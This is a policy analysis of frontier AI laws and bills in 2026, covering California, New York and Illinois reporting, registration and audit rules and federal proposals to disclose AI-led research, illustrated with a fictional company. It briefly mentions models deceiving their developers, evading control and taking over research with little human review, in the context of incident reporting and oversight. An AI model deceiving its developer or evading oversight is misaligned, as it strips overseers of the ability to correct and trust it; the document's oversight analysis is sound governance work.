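On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had published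 detailed technical and independent reports. Neither news account mentions a claim under SB 53. The choice of other laws makes sense, because SB 53's penalty section provides for up to $1 million per violation but doesn't mention court-ordered changes or the surrender of profits.

The state also had to subpoena OpenAI for information. Bonta's office served the investigative subpoena in September and said in November that the company had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

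In August, OpenAI proposed broadening SB 53 to require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for serious incidents, such as breaking through another organization's security and compromising its confidential data (quoted in Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This would extend the law to the period before deployment, but the state would still not learn of a training run without a serious incident. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, calls the law a "critical first step." It recommends that California build up independent evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

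### SB 813 and AB 1405

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills on independent checks of AI. Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for organizations that assess whether AI systems and models comply with state law, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. An earlier draft of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write the standards. The final version is voluntary, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and puts the framework under the existing Government Operations Agency, according to the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author.

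These laws could make SB 53 easier to check, since a verifier with access to a company's records could compare its framework with what it does with unreleased models. But a company has to invite the verifier in, and one that is hiding a model has a strong reason not to. A company could also let the verifier examine only its public products. AB 1405 has a similar limit. In July 2025 the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025) described the bill as setting minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute, but SB 53 doesn't require audits. The main benefit may come later, if California decides to require audits of frontier developers, because it will already have a pool of registered auditors and rules for them to follow. SB 53 itself may not last that long, because a federal law could override it.

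### The four test situations

The firm with the unreported large run breaks no rule by staying silent. If the firm is large, its framework must cover internal use and it might mention the model in its next summary, but a firm below the revenue line has no duties until it deploys the model or discovers a critical safety incident. SB 53 handles the series of small improvements better than the 2024 federal proposal because the model becomes a frontier model in the seventh round. No notice is due then, however, and if the firm has already released the model, its own framework determines when a new version is "substantially modified" and so needs another transparency report. In the rented or scattered run, computing at the four sites counts toward a single total, so the developer has the same duties as if it had used one cluster. The cloud companies have no duty to report, so Cal OES gets no second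 account of the run. In the AI-led research program, the firm could comply fully with SB 53 without ever mentioning that AI systems had taken over most of its research. The program would come up only if the firm assessed it as a catastrophic risk, if one of the firm's models deceived it in a way that met every condition for an incident, or if a protected employee reported a danger.

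## New York's registration duty and Illinois's outside audits

California doesn't keep a list of the developers that SB 53 covers, and nobody outside a company has to check what it files. New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53, including its definitions and its four kinds of document. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also requires large developers to register with the state. Illinois's SB 315 has a register too, and from 2028 it requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

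| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of large developers | None | From January 1, 2027, renewed every two years | From January 1, 2027, renewed every year |
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
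| Employees protected when they report violations | Those who handle incident risk | No provision in the Act | All employees |

### Who must register in New York

The final text of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The developer files the statement with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The requirement resembles a license, but the Act doesn't let DIGIT reject a statement because a model looks dangerous.

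The statement must give

- the developer's name and every other name it does business under;
- its main address and each of its New York offices;
- for a privately held company, everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years;
- three contact people, one of whom must answer questions from government.

A publicly traded company has to name only owners of 50% or more, and few such companies have an owner that large. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or the reported information changes materially. None of the required information describes a model, so a registered company can start a training run ten times larger than its last one without updating the statement.

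A company's first filing can still signal that it has begun training a frontier model. Suppose Larkspur, the fictional company with $2 billion in revenue, has never trained one before its August run. It becomes a large frontier developer when the run starts on August 1, so it needs a statement on file that day. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, so a rival or a journalist could see Larkspur's name appear and infer that the run had begun. Larkspur might not report anything to California until March 31, eight months later. Its next run would not be visible from the list, because its name would already be there.

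The list also helps officials notice when a company has stopped filing. Each quarter, DIGIT can check which registered companies haven't sent a summary of their internal-use risk assessments. California officials would first have to work out which companies owe a summary.

The Act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A chatbot available to New Yorkers clearly qualifies. But Larkspur could train a model in Texas, let only its California engineers use it and have no duties under the Act until release. Companies can therefore avoid the Act most easily with models they use only internally. A single engineer working on such a model from Manhattan might be enough to bring it under the Act, though the text doesn't define the required connection to New York any further.

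Penalties for not registering are small. After a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company covered. The Attorney General can also sue a large developer that fails to transmit a required document, which arguably includes a disclosure statement. The daily fine applies to anyone who develops a "large frontier model" without a filing, but the Act defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer." A court would probably overlook this drafting error, which Illinois's lawmakers copied.

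### Incident reports and the power to ask for more

New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A company therefore can't gain time by postponing its formal finding. But New York uses California's definition of an incident, so a model's deception of its developer is reportable only if the deception demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

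The Act is stricter than SB 53 about internal use. A developer that wants to send its summaries less often than every three months needs DIGIT's agreement, while in California it only has to inform the state. DIGIT may also pass the summaries to the Attorney General and other agencies. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the department's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines.

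DIGIT's rulemaking power may be the most useful part of the Act for finding unannounced training runs. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office," and a separate section lets DIGIT consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. DIGIT could ask each developer to list the models it is training and the computing it expects to use for each. The developer would then have to update its statement for each new run, because the run would be a material change. This would give New York something close to a training notice without another law.

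A developer might challenge such a rule in court, because the statute's examples of additional reporting are not much like a list of training runs. They are follow-up information on incidents, plans and protocols, and copies of frameworks. DIGIT would still have a reasonable case, since the examples are explicitly not exhaustive and the Act's stated purpose includes giving the government timely information about frontier models.

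### What the 2026 amendments changed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced that text with a version based on California's law.

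The original version of New York's AI safety law covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The final version dropped the cost test and adopted California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The original also covered distilled models if their computing cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq. The final Act doesn't mention distillation, so a distilled model now counts only if its own training passes 10^26 operations.

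The current threshold is much higher than a $5 million threshold would be. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, $5 million buys 2.5 million chip-hours. At 40% of the chip's top speed, that is enough for about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of the current threshold. A company could use a registered frontier model to produce a cheaper one of similar ability, and the new model would have no filings of its own.

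The amendments also changed who counts as a large developer. The original version covered companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. The final Act uses revenue instead. The spending test was better for finding hidden training, because a laboratory with rich investors and few sales could easily have met it. Such a laboratory can fall outside the revenue test, as it can in California.

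The final Act also drops the original version's requirement that developers test, before deployment, whether a model could be used to create another frontier model in a way that would increase the risk of critical harm. But it covers smaller disasters, because its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while the original's definition of critical harm started at 100.

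### Registration so far

New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Companies have until January 1, 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect, to register. Infobae and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* both name OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register, but neither reports that any company has done so. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against a company that didn't register.

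DIGIT is still hiring. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that in September Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, deputy director for the RAISE Act. Financial Services staff with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law. A new center at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will also help DIGIT by evaluating advanced AI systems and helping to review companies' frameworks. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). New York has made a better start than California, where a senior legislator was still unsure in August whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

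### How the Illinois audit works

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026, after it passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0. Most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, including a register much like New York's, kept by the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The duty to publish a framework begins on January 1, 2028. The duty to hire an auditor begins on that date or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

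The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports and send the state summaries of internal-use risk assessments. It also bans materially false statements. Incident reports, registration and whistleblower protections are in other sections, so they aren't directly part of the audit. The auditor would still see some of the developer's handling of incidents, because the framework must describe it and the developer must follow the framework.

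The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. The state doesn't approve or license auditors.

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer may impose security measures, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on company premises or restricting notes and copies. These limits make sense for files that a rival or a foreign government might want to steal, though a strict ban on notes would make it hard to compare thousands of records.

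In the report, the auditor states whether the developer has substantially complied and describes any material deviations and the reasons for them. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls and discloses its own methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. The Act requires the developer to hire an auditor each year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

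### Whether an auditor would find an unreleased model

The audit covers internal use. The framework must cover a developer's frontier models, released or not, and must address the catastrophic risk from internal use. Suppose Larkspur promises in its framework to assess every frontier model before its engineers start working with it. An auditor can ask for the January assessment and compare it with the summary Larkspur sent to the state.

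But the auditor can't tell whether Larkspur has assessed every model without a complete list of them. If Larkspur writes the list, it could leave a model off, just as it could in a report to the state. A good auditor would check the list against records that Larkspur keeps for other reasons, such as the log of jobs on its computing cluster. The log would show tens of thousands of chips working on one job from August 1 to November 20, and the auditor could ask what they were training. Financial auditors similarly trace shipments to invoices to find sales missing from the accounts.

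This comparison with internal records is the main advantage of an audit over self-reporting, but Illinois doesn't explicitly require it. The Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and they have a strong argument under it for seeing the logs, but it doesn't require them to look for undisclosed models or count training operations. The published report must describe the information reviewed, so outsiders should at least be able to see whether the auditor examined any training records.

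Even an auditor who found the August run might have nothing to report, because training a model in secret doesn't violate Section 10. The run would belong in the report only if Larkspur had broken a rule, for example by skipping an assessment it had promised in its framework. Larkspur could then redact details of the model as a trade secret, under the same rules as in California.

The state might not see those details either. The agency and the Attorney General can request the audit report, but the Act describes their copy as one "with redactions." Another provision exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain some. The Attorney General would probably need an investigation or a lawsuit to get an unredacted report. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model "is deployed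 plus 5 years," but it's unclear how that applies to a model it never deploys.

Illinois also amended its general Whistleblower Act to bar retaliation against employees who disclose a violation of the AI law in good faith. An engineer who knows only that an undisclosed run is under way has no violation to report in California. Much the same is true in Illinois if the engineer's company has registered, because the run is legal. But if the company is a large developer that works partly in Illinois and hasn't registered, the run itself breaks the law.

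### Objections to mandatory audits

The Illinois law requires audits only of developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Even a $2 million audit would cost such a company less than 0.4% of its revenue. Jeremy Kudon, who heads a coalition of start-ups called the American Innovators Network, told legislators that audits were an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). The revenue threshold means this objection mostly doesn't apply to the Illinois law. A small laboratory could be covered if a much larger company controlled it, but the parent company could then pay for the audit.

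Kudon and others also worried that each state's additions would undermine the common standard that companies wanted. Their concern is reasonable, since a developer will now have different deadlines and filings in three states. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which will have to pay for the audits, supported the bill. The Act lets a developer comply by following a designated federal law if that law requires equivalent independent audits.

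TechNet, an association of technology executives, raised a better objection. Its representative, Ninia Linero, said Illinois would be asking private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certifications, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Established auditing standards explain how to plan an audit and gather evidence, but not how to judge whether an AI company has adequately assessed a model's ability to evade control.

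Under the law, the auditor checks compliance, which is a narrower question than whether a model is safe. If a company promises in its framework to run a test before internal use, the auditor can find out whether it did. Vague frameworks make this much harder. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about which models needed extra safeguards under OpenAI's framework. An auditor could have examined the unpublished tests behind OpenAI's position, but would still have had to decide what an ambiguous sentence in the framework meant. Companies will probably write clearer frameworks once they know that an outsider will have to apply them.

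There may also be too few qualified auditors. The bill's House sponsor, Representative Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the work. Lawmakers also delayed the requirement from 2027 to 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that this leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise. That seems like enough time, because so few developers meet the threshold that a handful of capable teams could audit them all. It is harder to find people who understand frontier training and have no ties to the companies doing it.

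A small market also threatens auditors' independence. If only a handful of developers need audits, a specialist firm may depend on one of them for much of its income and hesitate to criticize it. The ban on result-based fees doesn't stop a developer from replacing its auditor the next year. The Act also doesn't penalize an auditor for careless work. An individual member of the audit team who has a conflict of interest, such as a former employee who still owns shares, apparently only has to disclose it. Illinois could have avoided much of this by assigning auditors itself and paying them from the fees it already collects from developers. The arrangement resembles ordinary company audits, which are useful despite the same conflict, but professional regulators oversee those.

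Supporters see audits as a modest first step. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, wrote in a statement to Capitol News Illinois that companies seem unable to reliably predict or control their own systems. He thinks transparency, testing and audits should be the minimum for accountability. The Daily Herald reported that Didech compared the law to the safeguards governments created for cars, electricity and air travel. On balance, the case for the audit is stronger than the case against it, because without one the state has no regular way to check a developer's filings against the developer's own records. No other state requires such audits, according to DLA Piper (2026), though Virginia has directed officials to study whether a system of independent verifiers would work.

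### The four test situations

A large firm with some connection to New York breaks the state's law if it makes the unreported large run without having registered. Once registered, it doesn't have to tell New York about the run. Illinois has the same registration rule, and from 2028 an auditor there could find the run in the cluster's logs, but the run would appear in the audit report only if the firm had also broken a rule in Section 10. Both states use California's cumulative count, so in the series of small improvements, a large firm that hadn't trained a frontier model before would have to register in both by the seventh round. An Illinois auditor could add up the rounds from internal records, but in either state the firm could distill the result into a new model and argue that the count starts again. Neither state requires the four cloud companies to report anything about the rented or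 scattered run. New York would have only the developer's registration, while an Illinois auditor could compare the cloud companies' invoices with the developer's list of models. The AI-led research program wouldn't appear in New York's standard filings unless DIGIT used its rulemaking power to ask about it. An Illinois auditor might notice the program when reviewing how the firm manages the risks of internal use, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to report how much of the research is done by AI systems. In any of these cases, an organization with less than $500 million in revenue wouldn't have to register in either state or hire an auditor in Illinois.

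## Federal frameworks and bills of 2026, including disclosure of AI-led research

Several federal proposals would require developers to disclose how much of their research AI systems are doing, which none of the three state laws requires. None of these proposals had become law by the start of December 2026, and the two federal arrangements already in place are voluntary.

### The executive order and the White House accord

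President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It asks companies to let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners," such as operators of critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order doesn't define a covered frontier model, but it gave the National Security Agency and other agencies until August 1 to develop a classified benchmark for identifying such models by their cyber capabilities. The order states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk.

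This review happens too late to reveal a training run while it is under way. Larkspur, the fictional company that trained a model from August 1 to November 20, let its engineers start using the model in January. If Larkspur first shares the model with a bank on June 1 and cooperates fully, the government's 30 days begin on May 2, nine months after the run started. If Larkspur never shares the model, it has nothing to provide under the order.

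In practice, the review may be less voluntary than it looks. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." Developers therefore have good reason to cooperate if they want to sell a model, but much less if they plan to keep it in-house.

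The White House accord of September 29, 2026 commits six technology companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is 308 words long, and by October 10 the administration had provided no details on how it would work, according to the Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026). An auditor with access to computing records could learn of a training run that outsiders don't know about, but news accounts of the accord describe no duty to tell the government about such a run. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law." He also said the time between model generations "is measured in weeks." If so, a yearly audit would often cover models the company had already replaced.

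### Introduced, leaked and outlined texts

Some of the 2026 proposals are bills before Congress, while others are leaked drafts, blog posts or advocacy papers.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | What developers would disclose | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 23 | Registration, audit reports, safety incidents, catastrophic risk from internal use | A new Under Secretary of Commerce |
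| Reworked FRONTIER Act | Reported in November, not introduced | More incidents, and AI systems' role in building new models | Not reported |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced November 10 | The model itself, with information on its training, tests and planned deployment | NSA |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October | Test findings | Not reported; evaluators would tell Commerce about imminent risks |
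| Anthropic CEO's outline | Blog post of November 30 | Possibly risk assessments made before training | Not reported |
| ARI's blueprint | Advocacy paper of August | How much AI research runs autonomously, and how much of it people review | A federal regulator |

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill is narrower than their earlier draft, which FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes as nearly 270 pages long, with provisions ranging from federal surveys to the impersonation of officials.

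*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the U.S. House of Representatives, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Like California, it includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in that count. The duties increase with a company's size, according to a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. The thresholds for a very large developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

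These tests would cover most of the well-funded laboratories that fall outside the state laws. A laboratory with sales of $20 million a year, or $60 million over three years, would meet the FRONTIER Act's tests if it also spent $1 billion on development, though its sales would be far below the states' threshold of $500 million in one year. A laboratory with no sales would still not be subject to the higher duties.

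Large developers would have to register, publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly compliance audit, and report catastrophic risk from their models, including from internal use. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO could examine unredacted records "at any time," so it would be more likely than a yearly auditor to notice an unannounced training run while it is under way. If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The summary describes no similar duty for a secret run that the IVO has not found to pose such a risk.

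The bill's penalties are far heavier than the states'. A company that failed to register could owe up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year, a thousand times the yearly total of New York's daily fines. The Secretary could also suspend a model's development or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and disobeying would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. But the bill as introduced doesn't require notice when training starts, so the government may not know about a project that the Secretary would need to suspend. As in New York, the public register could reveal a company's first frontier run but not its later ones.

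Trahan has since been reworking the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Politico report on the new version, which would expand incident reporting and require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement and undergo audits of it. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build their successors while people do little of the work. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

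This addition would make AI-led research much easier to detect, but its value depends on what counts as little human involvement. If an employee approves every experiment that an AI system proposes, at a rate of one every ten seconds, the company could claim that a human made each decision. A good definition would have to cover whether the employee had time to understand what they were approving.

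### Mandatory reviews and the developers' own proposals

The American AI Security Act would make the executive order's voluntary review mandatory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment, before first releasing the model or deploying it after a substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it without doing so if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk.

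The NSA would learn how a company had trained a model, which is more than the state laws require, but only after training and only for models the company plans to release. If "deployment" includes a company's own use of its model, the review would be much more useful, because it would come before the model could help build its successor. Commerce could settle much of this in the regulations the bill requires.

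Politico made Anthropic's draft bill public in October. The bill would require developers to test frontier models, disclose their findings and accept independent evaluation, according to a Reuters report relayed in Mehr News' *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*. Evaluators would examine laboratories periodically and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an evaluation. Commerce could then ask a judge to stop the model, but no agency could suspend its development or internal use on its own. The risk would have to reach $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Laboratories could pay their evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the result.

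Anthropic said the draft reflected a framework it had promoted since June. In an essay published with that framework, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests for several risks, including automated research and development, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Such a test measures whether a model could do research. A company could report accurate results without disclosing how much research it has already handed over to the model.

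Amodei went further on November 30 with what he called an early outline of possible legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), it included mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally, and evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies. If companies had to file those assessments with the government before training, the assessments would work much like the training notices the Commerce Department proposed in 2024.

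Amodei also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. If the wait began when training ended, Larkspur's engineers would break the rule by starting in early January, because they would have to wait until at least January 19, or February 18 under the longer period. An official would need to know when Larkspur finished the model and what its engineers were doing with it to notice the violation. A company that kept both facts to itself could ignore the wait, so this part of the plan depends on the embedded evaluators.

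OpenAI had published its own blueprint in June. The company proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's office for evaluating AI models, carry out mandatory evaluations but have no power to block a release. It also called for technical standards that would give policymakers "ongoing visibility" into progress toward recursive self-improvement, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. A leading developer has therefore publicly accepted that the government should be able to follow this progress, which makes it harder for the industry to call the idea extreme.

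Other lawmakers have proposed narrower reports or bans. In September, senators announced a measure under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure by certain AI companies, according to Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework would have developers promptly report "unsafe recursive self-improvement" and other serious incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A company could comply with Cantwell's rule without disclosing an AI-led research program that it considered safe.

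Representative Ro Khanna announced a bill to ban recursive AI until the government has set up safeguards. According to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report directly to a new federal agency, and developers who disabled logging could face criminal penalties. Enforcing such a ban would require better information than enforcing a reporting law, since a company that breaks the ban has a strong incentive to hide its work. Khanna's auditors and logging rules might be worth adopting even without the ban.

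### ARI's plan to measure AI-led research

In October 2026, ARI proposed that major developers disclose whether, and how much, they use their own AI to build new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). DiMolfetta noted that a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, was shaping the government's relationship with developers at the time. ARI had already described such filings in its August blueprint. The details below come from that blueprint, and the October version may differ.

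The August plan adapts two reports that public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies use Form 10-Q to report quarterly results and Form 8-K to disclose important events within days. Under the plan, developers would report every quarter on the automation of their AI research and file an extra report within four business days of discovering a material change. The plan covers developers that have trained or begun to train a model using at least 10^26 operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It has no revenue test, so an investor-funded laboratory that met both thresholds would have to file even if it had no sales.

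The main measure is the share of computing that goes to autonomous work. Developers would calculate it for each of four broad research categories that Congress would define in the statute. They would also report how much of the AI systems' output people examine. Estimates such as the human work hours that AI systems had replaced would only supplement these figures, because auditors can't check them as easily.

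Suppose Larkspur's experiments in one category use 4 × 10^25 operations in each of two quarters.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in all experiments | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Operations in experiments that AI systems chose and ran | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Autonomous share of computing | 25% | 75% |
| Results that AI systems produced | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Results that people examined | 5,000 | 3,000 |
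| Share examined | 25% | 5% |

A regulator who counted only operations would see no change, even though the other figures show AI systems taking over most of the experiments and people looking at far less of the systems' work. This is the main difference between ARI's measure and a compute threshold, which shows how much computing a company used but not who decided what to do with it.

A high rate of examination doesn't guarantee good oversight, since a tired engineer can approve 500 results without reading them properly. ARI would also have developers report on several conditions for meaningful oversight. People must be able to stop or change an AI system's output before it enters the wider research process, and must do so in practice. They also need enough time and information to check each automated action, and review procedures must leave them in control of what the systems decide.

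Congress could assign the filings to a single authority, such as the Commerce Department, or divide the work among several agencies. The filings would be confidential, with public summaries only for the category on safety, evaluation and oversight. If the regulator had questions about a filing, it could examine the developer's internal records or send an accredited verifier to do so. A developer would face penalties for knowingly false statements or for failing to keep the required records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone.

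### Trade secrets, disputed measures and burden

Developers could reasonably worry about trade secrets. A rival would like to know which parts of its research a competitor had handed over to AI systems, and investors might trade on a sudden jump. ARI proposes keeping most filings confidential, protecting them with security controls and exempting trade secrets from public-records requests. That would deal with ordinary disclosure but not with theft. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about Executive Order 14409, warning that model details concentrated in federal systems could become a target. A percentage of computing reveals much less than a description of a training method, so the government could limit the damage from a breach by collecting mostly numbers and leaving the underlying records with the companies.

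OpenAI, which publishes data on its own research, says that AI's role in coding and experiments is easy to measure but that the figures can be hard to interpret. As AI systems take over some tasks, researchers spend more time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and those tasks limit overall progress. AI systems could therefore do 90% of the experiments while research sped up only modestly. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, finds that some observers see AI-assisted research as the early stage of a self-improvement loop, while others see ordinary tools in a process that people still run.

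Even the autonomous share of computing depends on how it is defined. Suppose AI systems use 10^25 operations to find the best design for a model, and an employee then starts a training run with that design, using 2 × 10^26 operations. If only the experiments count as autonomous, the share is about 5%. If the training run also counts, because AI systems made the important decisions about it, the share is 100%. ARI leaves these measurement rules to the regulator. Until the regulator had written them, companies would be tempted to choose the definition that gave the lower figure, especially since a worrying report could lead to stricter reporting duties.

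ARI replies that uncertainty about self-improvement is a reason to collect the evidence, because companies now hold the best evidence and have an incentive to keep it private. This reply is convincing as long as regulators don't read too much into the figures. A comparison between two companies could easily mislead if they define autonomous work differently. The trend within one company is more reliable, provided the company uses the same method every quarter and explains any change.

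The burden seems manageable because the plan covers only a handful of companies that each spend at least $100 million a year on training, and the large developers already track some of this information for their own purposes. The four-day filings might cause more trouble, since engineers adopt new tools all the time and a company may not know when a gradual shift has become material. A numerical rule, such as a rise of ten percentage points since the last filing, would be crude but much easier to follow.

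*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, supports more government visibility into automated research, but says any policy should impose low costs or bring clear benefits even if the risks never materialize. It also warns against creating a regulator that others could misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. Confidential filings meet these criteria better than licensing because the government can collect them without deciding who may train a model.

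The government would also need people who can understand the filings. The Institute for Progress, the think tank behind those recommendations, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. Without technical staff, a regulator reading a filing could miss that the share of AI systems' results examined by people had fallen from 25% to 5% in three months.

### Federal law and the state laws

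Congress can preempt, or override, state laws on a subject. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at blocking state AI regulation, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. The three state laws will remain law unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would instead bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports for frontier AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the clause targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. States could still enforce generally applicable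 laws and regulate those who deploy and use AI.

Supporters of preemption want to avoid what Representative Scott Peters called a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement released by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. State rules differ fairly little so far, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions. The differences could become a burden if twenty states wrote their own audit rules, and a single federal audit would then be better for everyone.

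Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, states would lose some powers that the bill doesn't clearly replace. One is New York's rulemaking power, which the state could use to ask companies which models they are training. The Under Secretary would have what Trahan's office calls "narrow" authority to write rules. This includes raising the bill's compute and spending thresholds, but the summary doesn't mention lowering them.

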